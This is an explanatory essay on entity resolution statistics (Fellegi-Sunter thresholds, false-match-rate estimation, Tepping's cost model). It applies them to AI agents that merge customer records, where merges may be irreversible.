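# What entity resolution research teaches about irreversible merge decisions by AI agents

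## Linking records and merging them

Entity resolution means deciding which records refer to the same person, company or thing. Statisticians often call it record linkage, and people who tidy commercial databases call it deduplication. It is needed wherever records lack a shared, reliable identifier. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) reviews a range of uses. In the US census, students often appear twice because their university and their parents both count them. In the civil war in El Salvador, several organisations collected reports of the same deaths.

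Suppose a company tells an AI assistant to clean up its customer database, and the assistant finds two records for J. Smith at the same street address. One has a mobile number and three years of orders. The other has a work email address and an open complaint. The assistant can leave both alone, or it can link them by storing a statement that they match while keeping both records. It can also merge them into one record, so that the originals change, go out of use or disappear. Assistants can already merge records in commercial products. Attio, which makes customer-relationship software, documents a merge tool that assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can call, and its sample requests include "Combine John Smith's duplicate contact records into one".

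A name alone is weak evidence that two records describe the same person. Binette and Steorts cite a study of MEDLINE, the US database of medical literature, in which 15,980 of 15.3 million publications had a "J. Lee" among their authors, and more than two thirds of all authors shared a name with at least one other author. An address helps, but it can still leave the match uncertain. Winkler (2006), in *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions*, a report for the US Census Bureau, gives the elementary example of John A Smith, 16 Main Street, aged 16, and J H Smith, 16 Main St, aged 17. Winkler labels the examples "dependent on context" but treats these two records as one person and expects good software to match them. However, the middle initials differ, and two brothers born a year apart could produce the same two records.

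### From candidate pairs to a stored record

Entity resolution software usually works in stages. The survey *End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data* (2019) puts blocking first, then matching, then clustering. Binette and Steorts add a final stage, in which the program builds a single representative record for each entity.

A database of one million records contains almost 500 billion pairs, which is too many to compare. Programs therefore use blocking, which groups records that share some feature, such as surname or year of birth, and compare only the pairs inside each group. They treat records in different groups as non-matches without comparing them. Binette and Steorts point out that grouping by gender and birth year amounts to assuming that those fields contain no errors. If one of the two J. Smith records has a mistyped birth year, the program will never compare them. Some programs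 make several passes, sorting the file differently each time, to catch pairs that a single pass would miss.

A matcher, which may be a rule, a statistical model or a language model, then scores each surviving pair. The simplest rule accepts a pair if the records agree on every field they share, and a looser one tolerates a fixed number of disagreements. Better matchers allow for misspellings by counting how many letters must change to turn one name into the other. They also give more weight to agreement on rare values. Winkler's example is the surname Martinez, which is stronger evidence of a match in Minneapolis than in Los Angeles, where the name is common and two records that share it may well belong to different people.

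The program can use the score to estimate a match probability, which is the probability that two records refer to the same entity given the evidence compared. It can then accept the match above an upper threshold, reject it below a lower one, or send a pair in the review band between them to a person for clerical review. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalized this scheme mathematically in 1969, including the rule for placing the thresholds.

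Clustering uses these decisions about pairs to group records into sets. If the program has matched record A with B, and B with C, it must determine whether all three describe one customer, even though A and C may have little in common. A single wrong match in such a chain can join large groups of records that belong to different customers. Each resulting cluster is supposed to represent one entity.

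The last step is to write the result somewhere, and entity resolution researchers have paid less attention to it than to the earlier steps. The workflow in the 2019 survey ends with clusters. Binette and Steorts cover how to build a representative record, but largely as preparation for statistical analysis. A statistician normally still has the source files and can rerun the whole process with a different threshold if the results look odd. A sales department that merges two customer records changes the source files themselves, so it may not have the originals to start again from.

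### Why the two errors are not mirror images

An entity resolution system can make two kinds of error. A false merge joins records that belong to different entities, and a missed match leaves two records of one entity apart. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (Beránek, 2026) represents a false merge as {A, B} → X, where A and B are different entities and X is the resulting single record, and a missed match as A → {A₁, A₂, …}, where one entity is scattered over several records. Repairing a false merge is different from repairing a missed match, although the notation makes the two errors look symmetrical.

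After a missed match, both records still exist and can be joined if later evidence shows that they belong together. Winkler cites an example from the economists Abowd and Vilhuber, a file of a billion records on quarterly employment in California over twenty years. In any quarter, between 1 and 2% of the Social Security numbers are wrong, which breaks each worker's history in about two places and distorts estimates of jobs gained and lost. But the pieces are all still in the file, and linkage software can rejoin them.

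A false merge is hard to reverse because many different pairs of original records could have produced the same merged record. Suppose the merged J. Smith record has ten values, such as a phone number, an email address and several orders, and the database didn't record where each came from. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to divide those values between the two original records. Someone who knows both customers may be able to pick the right one, but the merged record alone isn't enough to identify it, and any values the merge discarded are missing. Splitting the record therefore requires information about its history that merging didn't require and may have removed.

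A missed match can do lasting harm even if the records can be joined later. Binette and Steorts describe how Georgia required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, so a typing error could put a registration on hold. A clerk can join the records the following week, but if the election took place in between, the voter cannot get that vote back.

### What makes a merge hard to undo

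A merge can be irreversible for three reasons. It may overwrite the original data, it may spread to other systems that hold copies, and people or programs may act on the merged record before anyone notices the error. *Merge records*, a help page for the customer database HubSpot, illustrates all three and states that users cannot unmerge records.

Overwriting is the easiest to see. Where two records conflict, HubSpot keeps the primary record's value by default, although the person merging can choose otherwise. When the merge changes a value, the date shown beside it becomes the date of the merge. HubSpot adds some values together, so merging a contact who submitted three forms with one who submitted two produces a contact with five submissions. If only one J. Smith was a marketing contact, the merged J. Smith is still a marketing contact.

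HubSpot does keep some information about the original records. The merged record contains the combined history of both originals' values, their old identification numbers, and the name of whoever merged them. For merges made in one particular tool, users can also export the values from before the merge, going back 90 days. Someone could reconstruct a good deal from this by hand, but HubSpot has no function that sorts the data back into two records. HubSpot's instructions for programmers, *Merge contacts*, state that the joint history can be viewed but the contacts cannot be separated. The suggested workaround is to delete the second customer's email address from the merged record and create a new contact with it, but the instructions include no step for moving that customer's past calls and notes to the new contact.

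A merge can lose information even when the product deactivates the second record instead of absorbing it. Microsoft's *Detect duplicate records*, a guide to its business software, describes a merge that keeps the primary record and deactivates the secondary one. But according to a Microsoft support article, merging accounts in Dynamics 365 changes the field showing who last modified each attached note. The name of the user who performed the merge replaces the earlier name, which nobody can restore. The field for the note's creator does not change.

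Copies are harder to control because they sit in databases outside the merging program. By default, HubSpot gives the merged record a new identification number, and it acknowledges that this can break outside programs that rely on the old ones. HubSpot is testing a version that keeps the primary record's number. If a business also uses Salesforce, another customer database, only the primary contact continues to exchange data with it. If the second J. Smith also had a Salesforce record, that record remains there but no longer receives or sends updates. Restoring the HubSpot records would not by itself reconnect it.

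A wrong merge can keep causing errors after it is made. HubSpot permanently ties the second contact's email address to the primary contact. So if the two J. Smiths are different people, and the second one fills in a form next month from a new computer, the answers are added to the first one's record. Somebody will have to sort out each new item added this way. HubSpot's standard merge also removes both contacts from any automated sequences they were in, so a reminder that one of them was due to receive may never go out. Even software that keeps good records of the merge can't recall a letter that has reached the wrong person.

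Products differ a great deal in how much of a merge they let users reverse. Adobe's *Find and Merge Duplicate People*, for the marketing program Marketo, warns that merging is permanent. Less Annoying CRM's *Undoing a merge* describes an undo button that works on one pair at a time, and warns that bulk merges are sometimes impossible to undo in bulk. Affinity's *How to merge duplicates* says that an administrator can undo a merge of two people made in its duplicate-management tool, but that the same merge made from a profile page is permanent. An assistant that knows only that "Affinity supports undo" could therefore merge two people from a profile page in the false belief that the merge can be undone. Even where undo is available, it mostly addresses the overwriting and does not affect the copies or the letters.

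### What an agent adds

The programs described so far compare the records they receive and report whether they match. An agent here means an AI system that plans steps, calls tools and changes data without a person approving each step. In *Agentic ER* (ER stands for entity resolution), Papadakis, Korovesis and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how such a system would handle duplicate records. They call existing methods passive because these methods take the available evidence as fixed and decide once, even when they use a language model to compare two records. Their agent instead repeats a loop until its decisions are stable.

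The agent starts by planning which records to compare and deciding whether it needs more evidence or is already certain enough to stop. It then acts. For the two J. Smiths, it might run a quick comparison of the fields, look up the email address on the web, inspect other records at the same street address, put the two into a "provisional cluster", or ask a human. It observes the result, which may count for or against a match. Finally, it updates its beliefs, for instance by revising the probability that the two records match, and plans again.

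An agent that can look up more information has a chance of finding matches that the original records don't reveal. Winkler's table of examples includes Gillian Jones, aged 24, and Jilliam Brown, aged 43, who have different addresses. A matcher that compares only names, ages and addresses would reject the pair. Someone who learns that the first was a medical student twenty years ago, and that the second is a doctor who attended the same university, might well conclude that they are the same woman.

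The provisional cluster and the question to a human are the two actions that bear most directly on irreversibility. If the stored records stay as they are, a provisional cluster is a set of provisional links: the agent acts on them for now, keeps looking for evidence, and can remove them at little cost. Papadakis and colleagues also suggest asking a person about pairs that are high-stakes or that stay ambiguous. But they do not set out what should turn a provisional cluster into a permanent change, beyond saying that the loop runs until it meets a stopping condition. Nor does the goal they give the agent help much. It is to maximise the expected value of

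accuracy − λ₁ · cost − λ₂ · latency,

where latency is the time taken and the two λs set how heavily cost and delay count. No term covers how hard an action is to undo. Suppose two agents make the same mistakes at the same speed and price, and one leaves removable links while the other rewrites the customer database. They get the same score, unless the designer builds the difference into the measure of accuracy.

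*Agentic ER* is a vision paper that proposes an architecture and a research programme. It reports no experiment, so it does not show whether such an agent would make fewer false merges than an ordinary matcher. It predicts that errors from early steps will compound in later ones in ways that are hard to track, and notes that an agent may run out of budget halfway and have to commit on incomplete evidence.

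In response, Beránek adds that an agent's own searches may produce misleading evidence. An agent that already suspects both records refer to John Smith of Acme may search for "John Smith Acme" and find a page about him. The page matches the query because the agent based the query on its guess, so it is not independent evidence that the second record is his. Beránek calls this apparent verification and offers it as a possible mechanism, but does not measure how often it occurs.

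Companies that connect assistants to customer databases set different limits on merging. Attio offers a merge tool but asks the user to confirm any operation that writes data, so an assistant working under that rule is not yet an agent in the strict sense. HubSpot's documentation, last changed in November 2026, lists creating and editing contacts among assistants' permissions, but not merging them. However, a developer can let an agent merge contacts by connecting it directly to HubSpot's general programming interface, which has a merge command.

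## How the three decision zones are derived

Fellegi and Sunter derived the two thresholds around the review band in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Ten years earlier, Howard Newcombe and colleagues had linked vital records by computer, giving more weight to an agreement if it was common among true matches and rare among chance pairs. Fellegi and Sunter acknowledge that their rule is much like Newcombe's, but they also proved that no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided, given the same comparisons and the same limits on error.

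### Turning agreements into weights

The program first compares two records field by field and codes the results in a list, which Fellegi and Sunter call the comparison vector and write as γ. An entry might be "surname agrees", "surname agrees and is Brown" or "birth date missing on one record". Two probabilities describe each possible vector:

m(γ) = the probability of γ if the two records match

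u(γ) = the probability of γ if they do not match

The likelihood ratio, m(γ)/u(γ), measures how strongly the comparison favours a match.

With many fields, there are too many possible vectors to estimate a probability for each. Fellegi and Sunter therefore assume that the fields are independent, both among matching pairs, where an error in the name makes an error in the address no more likely, and among non-matching pairs, where a chance agreement on the name makes a chance agreement on the address no more likely. The ratio for the whole vector is then the product of the ratios for the fields. The logarithm of a field's ratio is its weight, and the weights add up to the logarithm of the ratio for the whole vector. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point of weight doubles the odds of a match.

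Fellegi and Sunter's formulas for names give more weight to agreement on a rare name. Suppose a share p of people have a certain surname and errors are rare. The probability that two records both contain that surname is about p if they belong to the same person and about p² if they belong to different people. The ratio is about 1/p, so agreement on a surname that one person in 50,000 has multiplies the odds that the records belong to the same person by about 50,000. If either record lacks a surname, the weight is zero and the odds don't change.

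For a worked example, take two files that each list the same 100,000 people once. They form 10 billion pairs, of which 100,000 match, so the prior odds of a match are about 1 to 100,000. Suppose the files contain three fields with these probabilities of agreement:

| Field | m | u | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.051 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.001 | 970 | 0.030 |
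| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.005 | 160 | 0.201 |

If all three fields agree, the odds of a match are

(1/100,000) × 95 × 970 × 160 ≈ 147 to 1,

which is a match probability of about 0.993. If only the postcode disagrees, 0.201 replaces 160. The odds fall to 0.185 to 1 and the match probability to about 0.16. The person may have moved, but on these figures it is likelier that two people share a surname and a birth date. The same arithmetic gives the expected number of pairs for every combination:

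| Fields that agree | Weight | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 23.8 | 73,720 | 500 |
| Surname, birth date | 14.2 | 18,430 | 99,500 |
| Birth date, postcode | 12.9 | 3,880 | 49,500 |
| Surname, postcode | 8.8 | 2,280 | 499,500 |
| Birth date only | 3.3 | 970 | 9.85 million |
| Surname only | −0.8 | 570 | 99.4 million |
| Postcode only | −2.0 | 120 | 49.5 million |
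| None | −11.7 | 30 | 9.84 billion |

### The rule and its proof

Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions: link, non-link and possible link. The possible links are the review band. The user sets limits on two errors:

μ = the probability of a link, given that the records do not match

λ = the probability of a non-link, given that the records match

The rule sorts the comparison vectors from the highest ratio to the lowest. It links vectors from the top down until their u values add up to μ, and rejects vectors from the bottom up until their m values add up to λ. The vectors left in the middle are possible links. If adding a whole vector would exceed a limit, the rule decides some of its pairs at random so that the error exactly equals that limit.

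Suppose the user of the two files sets μ at one in a million and λ at 1.69%. Linking every pair in the top row, where all fields agree, uses only a twentieth of μ, but linking the whole second row as well would exceed μ about tenfold. The rule therefore links all the pairs in the top row and a random 9.5% of those in the second, and it rejects the bottom four rows. About 662,000 pairs go to reviewers, and only 22,800 of them match. If the user lowers λ to 1%, most of the pairs that agree only on birth date also go to review, which raises the total under review to about 7.7 million.

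The proof uses the likelihood-ratio test from classical statistics. The hypothesis is that two records do not match, a link rejects it, and μ is the accepted rate of false alarms. Linking on a vector adds u to the false alarms and m to the true matches, so the best rule for a fixed μ links on the vectors with the highest m/u. Any rule that replaces one of these with a lower-ratio vector gets fewer true matches for the same μ. The same argument, starting from the lowest m/u, shows that the rule correctly identifies the most non-matches for a given λ.

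Every pair receives one of the three decisions, so

P(possible link | match) = 1 − λ − P(link | match)

P(possible link | non-match) = 1 − μ − P(non-link | non-match)

The rule maximises the last term in each line, which minimises the left-hand side. The undecided share is therefore as small as possible among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs separately, so the total is also as small as possible, whatever proportion of the pairs match. This is why the theorem does not include the prior odds.

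If the user tolerates enough error, the two thresholds meet and the review band disappears, which Fellegi and Sunter treat as a special case of their theory. An agent that has nobody to ask and accepts or rejects every pair at a single cutoff is an example of this case.

### A small error rate across ten billion pairs

The theorem doesn't account for the prior odds, which can mislead its users. μ is the share of non-matching pairs that the rule links, and the example has almost 10 billion non-matching pairs. With μ at one in a million, the rule makes about 10,000 false links. It also finds about 75,500 of the 100,000 true matches, so nearly 12% of its links are false. If only 10,000 people appeared in both files, about half the links would be false even if the rule found every match.

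Most of those 10,000 errors come from the 9.5% of pairs with different postcodes that the rule randomly selects to link. Each has a match probability of just 0.16, and the rule links it because the false-link rate would otherwise be below μ. If the user sends all pairs with different postcodes to review instead, about 500 false links remain. Fellegi and Sunter also give a version without the random step, in which the user picks the thresholds and these determine the error levels.

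Anyone about to merge records needs to know the false-match rate, the share of links that are false. *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (Winkler, 2007) defines error this way. In *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model*, Block (2018) of Elections Canada, which keeps the national register of voters, proposes adapting the decision rule to this definition by comparing the match probability itself with a stated tolerance. If all the probabilities are right, this is mathematically equivalent to the 1969 rule. But a tolerance of 1%, unlike a weight of 14.2, means something to the people who have to live with the errors.

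Blocking raises the odds that a compared pair is a match by removing most non-matching pairs in advance. In one pair of 1990 census files, Winkler compared only records from the same census block with the same first letter of the surname. This cut about 182 million possible pairs to 116,305, of which 10,096 (about one in twelve) matched. However, the non-matches that remain after blocking are largely neighbours and relatives, who have more in common than strangers, so the u values for the whole file are too low for them.

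An agent that retrieves two J. Smith records has the same problem. The probability that the records match depends partly on how many other people could have produced a similar pair, and the records do not contain that number.

### Where the assumptions fail

Families break the independence assumption because relatives often share a surname, an address and a phone number. Winkler's *Matching and Record Linkage* (1993) reports that in census files, departures from independence were moderate among matches but dramatic among non-matches, such as husband and wife or brother and sister at one address. Names also vary by ethnicity, so two different people with the same first name are more likely than chance to share a last name (Resnick, 2017).

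Twins are an extreme case. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people in the example live with a twin who has the same surname. Each twin's record in one file resembles the other twin's record in the second file as closely as a true match would. This creates about 740 false pairs that agree on all three fields, in addition to the 500 expected under independence. The share of false pairs among all pairs that agree on all three fields rises from 0.7% to about 1.7%.

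Fellegi and Sunter warned that the weights would lose their meaning as probabilities if the fields were not independent, but they believed the linkage would be "quite robust" given enough identifying information. Both can be true because the weights may still rank the pairs correctly when the probabilities are wrong. A clerk working through a ranked list mostly needs the ranking, but an agent that merges whenever the match probability exceeds 0.99 needs that probability to be accurate.

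The theorem also assumes that m and u are known, but in practice the program usually has to estimate them from the files. With three independent fields, it can observe seven frequencies, such as the share of pairs that agree on all three. These give seven equations in seven unknowns: three m values, three u values and the number of matches. Fellegi and Sunter solve the equations directly. Later programs often use the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating which pairs match and re-estimating m and u. The two groups EM finds are not guaranteed to be the matches and the non-matches. Winkler's 1993 chapter reports that, with names and addresses, EM tends to separate pairs that share an address from pairs that don't.

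Fellegi and Sunter allow weights to be reused on new files if the population and the process that produces the records stay the same. Even neighbouring areas can fail this condition. Winkler, in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* (2011), reports that the best weights differed significantly between a city and its suburbs, so the Census Bureau estimated them separately for 457 regions in 1990. During that work, clerical review surged in three regions within a week. Two keypunch operators had bypassed the checks on year of birth, which made ages useless for comparison. The program had re-estimated its weights and widened the review band, which would not have happened with fixed weights.

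Another weakness is that the rule judges each pair separately. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) points out that comparing record A₁ with B₁ and B₂, and A₂ with B₁, often settles whether A₂ matches B₂. Programs can use this by allowing each record only one match in the other file. Winkler's 2006 overview describes a household that appears in one file as husband, wife, daughter and son, and in the other without the husband. A program that gives each person in turn the best match still available can pair the husband with the wife, the wife with the daughter and the daughter with the son. Choosing all the matches together avoids this. But the one-match restriction requires files without internal duplicates, and a customer database that needs cleaning contains many.

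Finally, the error levels hold only if somebody correctly resolves the pairs in the review band. Armstrong (1990), in *Weight Estimation for Record Linkage*, states that a manual procedure must settle these pairs "without error". Reviewers make mistakes, and some organisations cannot use them at all. Block considers it unrealistic for Elections Canada to contact voters about doubtful pairs, given the time, the expense and the burden on the voters. Block notes that without that option, the organisation has to drop one of its two error tolerances, leaving that kind of error uncontrolled.

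### Estimated and actual false-match rates

Under good conditions, statistical matching can be very accurate. Winkler reports that extensive field checks of the 1990 census matching found a false-match rate of 0.2%, though 200 people had reviewed the difficult cases. The rate is much harder to know without such checks. Binette and Steorts cite several studies in which projects did not achieve the error rates they had set under the Fellegi-Sunter rule.

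Belin's *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques* reports an early test of a matching program on records from a 1986 trial census in Los Angeles, for which clerks had established the true matches. When the program's tolerable false-match rate was set at 1%, 6.0% of the declared matches were false. The actual rate was 3.7% at a setting of 0.01%, and 0.67% at a setting of one in 100 million. Belin attributes the gap to the independence assumption. Different denominators may also explain part of it, because the program, as Belin describes it, adds up probabilities of the kind defined in 1969, which are shares of non-matching pairs, while the observed rate is a share of declared matches. In either case, users who relied on the setting to predict how many links would be wrong would have greatly underestimated the errors.

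Belin's remedy was to use data from earlier linkages. The method models the weights of declared matches as a mixture of two bell-shaped curves, one for true matches and one for false ones, and fits them partly with checked data from another place. Using Los Angeles data, it predicted a false-match rate of 1.39% in St Louis at a cutoff where the actual rate was 1.24%. It was less accurate with St Louis data, predicting 2.8% in Los Angeles where the actual rate was 0.5%, though overestimating the rate is safer than underestimating it before a merge.

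*A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage* (Belin and Rubin, 1995) extended the approach to estimate the false-match rate at every possible cutoff. Winkler's overview reports that this works only when the two curves are well apart, which rules out most business lists and poor-quality lists of people. In some business lists, perhaps 40 to 60% of true matches differ significantly in both name and address. Winkler's 2007 method needs no checked examples. It provisionally treats very high-scoring pairs as matches and very low-scoring pairs as non-matches, then fits the rest. It estimated false matches reasonably well in two of three sets of census files, and Winkler had no explanation for the weaker result in the third. He concludes in the same paper that estimating error rates without checked examples is "likely impossible" in general.

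Newer software has not removed the problem. In *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) tested two programs that give match probabilities, fastLink and FlexRL, on surveys with known true matches. The simplest way to estimate the number of false links is to add up the chance of error in each one, so 1,000 links with a match probability of 0.99 should include about ten false ones. In an Italian household survey, this method gave an estimate of about 13% false links for fastLink, when the true figure was 70%. For FlexRL, the estimate was 32% and the true figure was 42%. In a US survey of older people, the estimate for FlexRL was too high, at about 29% against a true 10%. The Italian test was hard because the programs had only sex, birth year, region, marital status and education to go on, but fastLink's match probabilities did not reflect that difficulty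 as they should have.

Robach and colleagues propose adding artificial records to one of the files, so that any link to an artificial record must be false. If the artificial records number a tenth of the real ones and receive 12 links, the real records probably have about 120 false links. On average, these estimates were off by about 15% of the true rate, although for fastLink on the US survey the estimate was 14 percentage points too high. The method needs only a list of links, so in principle it can test any matcher, as long as the test runs before any records are merged.

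Block's proposal for Elections Canada also adds up the chances of error, but it calculates them differently. Take pairs with similar names and different addresses, such as Robert J Smith and Bob Smith. Only about 0.01% of different people would share a typical birth date by chance, so among a million such pairs, about 100 would agree on birth date by chance. If 1,087 agree, about 987 of them must be true matches, and each agreeing pair has a match probability of about 0.91. This method doesn't assume that names and addresses are independent, but it does assume that different people share a birth date only by chance, which is untrue of twins. Block had not yet compared the resulting error rates with known matches.

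The actual error rate also depends heavily on the matcher. In *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019), reviewers checked links between historical California voter registers without knowing which program had made them. Excluding pairs they could not settle, they estimated that 27% of fastLink's links were false, compared with 11% for a Bayesian model. A good result for one matcher on one file is therefore weak evidence about another matcher or another file.

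### Review as a cost, and nothing for reversibility

Fellegi and Sunter minimise the review band because possible links require "expensive manual linkage operations", and having many of them makes the linkage "of doubtful utility". This makes sense for a statistical office that still has its source files, but it can be the wrong aim when nobody can undo a merge. Leaving two J. Smith records apart for another month may do very little harm, yet every undecided pair counts against the rule. The rule also has nothing like a provisional link, since a possible link waits for a clerk.

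The 1969 paper lets users assign a loss to each decision and choose μ and λ to minimise the expected total, and Tepping had proposed a model based on losses a year earlier. A designer could therefore assign a large loss to a false link that leads to a permanent merge. But the theory has only one kind of link, so a removable link and a merge that deletes the originals get the same threshold unless someone sets a different μ for each.

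Block comes closer to the problem by noting that Elections Canada considers false matches more serious than missed ones, partly because false matches are harder to correct later. But Block's formula has no term for the difficulty of correction, which can affect the outcome only through the tolerance that someone at Elections Canada chooses.

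## What wrong merges cost, and how cost moves the thresholds

A designer can assign a cost to each outcome and choose the action with the lowest expected cost, instead of limiting error rates. Tepping showed how in *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (1968), using an example from the subscriber lists of two large magazine publishers.

### Five actions and their prices

When a subscription order arrived, the publisher's program had to decide whether it came from somebody already on the list. Staff at one publisher estimated the cost of five possible actions, depending on whether the order and the existing record really belonged to the same person:

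| Action | Cost if they match | Cost if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Link | $0.00 | $6.01 |
| Link provisionally and seek more information | $0.41 | $1.13 |
| Wait and seek more information | $0.77 | $0.77 |
| Treat as separate provisionally and seek more information | $0.82 | $0.41 |
| Treat as separate | $2.59 | $0.00 |

The figures cover both the work involved and the consequences of a mistake. A permanent false link costs more than twice as much as a missed match, while a provisional one costs only $1.13, presumably because somebody is already checking it.

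If P is the match probability, the expected costs are:

link = 6.01(1 − P)

link provisionally = 0.41P + 1.13(1 − P)

wait = 0.77

treat as separate provisionally = 0.82P + 0.41(1 − P)

treat as separate = 2.59P

The cut-offs are the values of P at which the lowest-cost action changes. Linking for good and linking provisionally cost the same when 4.88(1 − P) = 0.41P, which gives P = 0.92. The same calculation for the other two cut-offs gives 0.64 and 0.19. So the program should link for good above 0.92, link provisionally between 0.64 and 0.92, separate provisionally between 0.19 and 0.64, and separate for good below 0.19.

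Waiting is never the cheapest action. Even at 0.64, where the provisional actions are most expensive relative to the alternatives, they cost 67 cents, while waiting costs 77 cents. At these prices, the publisher does better to act on its best guess while it checks than to do nothing.

Tepping tried the rule on about 10,000 orders from a four-month period. Comparing each order with subscribers who had the same post office and first four letters of the surname produced 192,125 pairs. At least two people independently judged whether each pair matched. Tepping sorted the pairs into 52 classes by how their fields compared, and used the share of matches in each class as its match probability. On this sample, the new rule had an expected cost of $946.59, compared with $1,800 for the publisher's existing rule, which its designers had based on intuition.

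Much of the saving came from linking less firmly. In one class of 544 pairs, 87.5% matched. The old rule linked them all permanently, which created 68 false links and cost $408.68. Linking them provisionally cost $272.00. In another class, 26 of 56 pairs matched. The old rule permanently linked all 56 at a cost of about $180, while provisionally separating them cost about $34. But the old rule also wasted effort on checking. It provisionally linked 161 pairs, of which only 13 matched, at a cost of $172.57. Separating them permanently would have cost $33.67.

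The halved cost is an estimate that probably overstates the new rule's savings slightly, because Tepping used the same sample to calculate the match probabilities and the savings. The publisher's staff also called their prices tentative, and a planned closer investigation of some pairs never took place.

The model can also be used to decide when more evidence is worth having. Suppose comparing another field, such as phone number, splits a class of pairs in two. The expected cost falls only if the two groups now call for different actions; otherwise it stays the same. An agent should therefore pay for a search only if the result could change what it does. At the publisher's prices, even a search that established with certainty whether two records match would be worth at most 67 cents per pair.

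### When a false link costs a hundred times more

A magazine publisher could correct a false link fairly cheaply. Permanently merging two different customers might cost far more. The table below gives the match probability needed to justify a permanent link at three different costs of a false link. These probabilities are new calculations based on the publisher's costs, and Tepping did not publish them.

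| Cost of a false final link | Only final actions available | Waiting also available | Waiting and provisional actions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.01 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| $60.10 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| $601 | 0.9957 | 0.9987 | 0.9993 |

The cut-off for a final link rises with the price of a wrong merge, and it also rises when the program has more actions to choose from. A program that must either link or separate for good should link at a match probability of 0.70, because the only alternative is a likely missed match. If it can also wait, at a cost of 77 cents, waiting is cheapest between about 0.30 and 0.87. If it can link provisionally as well, a final link must be cheaper than a provisional one, which costs only about 41 cents when the records almost certainly match.

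The small difference between the last two figures in the bottom row nearly halves the allowed rate of false links, from about one in 780 at 0.9987 to about one in 1,460 at 0.9993. The best of the publisher's larger classes would meet neither threshold, because seven of its 1,496 pairs did not match. Linking all the pairs permanently cost $42 at the original price per false link. At $601 per false link it would cost $4,207, compared with $618 for linking them provisionally.

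These calculations assume that a wrong provisional link still costs $1.13, which is true only if its effects are easy to reverse. Suppose the program acts on the link by sending one J. Smith's correspondence to the other, which raises the cost of a wrong provisional link to $50. If a false final link costs $601, waiting then becomes the cheapest action between about 0.88 and 0.99. So an agent shouldn't treat a link as provisional just because the database allows it to be removed.

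Tepping recommends separate rules where the costs differ. The publisher needed one rule for orders and others for changes of address, complaints and cancellations. A designer could likewise give an agent one set of costs for merges it can undo and another for merges it can't. In Affinity, for example, the agent could need a much higher match probability to merge two people from a profile page than to merge the same two in the duplicate-management tool.

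The model assigns costs to each pair separately, so it leaves out any damage that a false link does to other records already joined to either record in the pair. It can also link one order to several subscribers, which Tepping suggests resolving in a later stage.

### A formula for any set of costs

Verykios, Elmagarmid and Moustakides (2001), in *Cost Optimal Record/Entity Matching*, extended the approach to any number of actions. Take two actions, i and j, where i treats the records more like a match. Let cᴹ be the cost of an action if the records match, cᵁ its cost if they don't, and π the share of all pairs that match. Then i is cheaper than j when

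m(γ)/u(γ) > (cᵢᵁ − cⱼᵁ)/(cⱼᴹ − cᵢᴹ) × (1 − π)/π.

The numerator of the first fraction is the extra cost of action i if the records differ, and the denominator is what the action saves if they match. The second fraction is the odds against a match before any comparison. The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio that Fellegi and Sunter use, so a program that already calculates their weights needs only new thresholds.

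For the magazine publisher, the program should link a pair for good rather than provisionally only if the odds of a match are at least 4.88/0.41, or 11.9 to 1, which is a match probability of 0.92. In the earlier example of two files that list the same 100,000 people, the prior odds against a match are about 100,000 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 1.19 million. Pairs that agree on surname, birth date and postcode have a ratio of about 14.7 million, so the program should link them for good. If a false link costs $601, the required ratio rises to about 146 million, and the program should link the same pairs only provisionally.

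The 1969 rule also linked some of the pairs that agree on surname and birth date but not postcode, although their match probability is only 0.16. At the publisher's prices, the program should treat them all as separate.

Verykios and colleagues applied their formula to the publisher's costs and confirmed that waiting is never the best option. Waiting beats a provisional link only if the odds of a match are below 1 to 1, and it beats provisional separation only if the odds are above 7.2 to 1, so no pair can meet both conditions.

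They also tested the method on a million pairs of artificial records, half of which matched. The total cost was $222,700 when the method compared one field, $18,791 with four fields and $1.90 with ten. The last figure is less than the cost of a single missed match. Software generated the records and their errors, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on real customer files.

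### Leaving a record undecided

Judging pairs one at a time can go wrong when a record has several plausible matches. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (Sadinle, 2016) gives the example of a John Doe born in 1990, with no day or month recorded. The other file contains John M. Doe, John H. Doe and John G. Doe, all born that year. If the three are equally likely, none can have a match probability above one third. A program that links only pairs with a probability above one half will leave John Doe unlinked, even if he is certainly one of the three. A program that looks for the most likely set of matches may choose among the three arbitrarily.

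Sadinle's method makes one decision per record instead of one per pair. The program can link the record to a particular candidate, declare that it has no match, or leave it undecided, perhaps for a person to resolve. Each outcome has a loss:

R = leaving the record undecided

N = declaring no match when there is one

F = linking the record when it has no match

W = linking the record to the wrong candidate when another is right

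W can be larger than F because linking John Doe to the wrong candidate also prevents the right candidate from being matched correctly. If F and N are each at least twice R, and W is at least as large as F, the rule with the lowest expected loss is:

link to a candidate if P(candidate) > 1 − R/F + (W − F)/F × P(some other candidate)

declare no match if P(no match) > 1 − R/N

otherwise, leave the record undecided.

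Suppose R is 1, N is 4, F is 10 and W is 20. If the leading candidate has a probability of 0.93 and the only alternative is no match, the cut-off is 0.90 and the program links the record. If the remaining probability is instead split between another candidate at 0.05 and no match at 0.02, the cut-off rises to 0.95 and the program leaves the record undecided. An agent that looked only at the leading candidate's probability would treat the two cases alike.

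If R is $0.77, N is $2.59, and F and W are both $6.01, this rule leaves a record with one candidate undecided when the match probability is between 0.30 and 0.87. This is the same range in which waiting was best in the earlier calculations without provisional actions. However, Sadinle assumes that neither file contains duplicates, and the method has no provisional link, so an undecided record brings no benefit while it waits.

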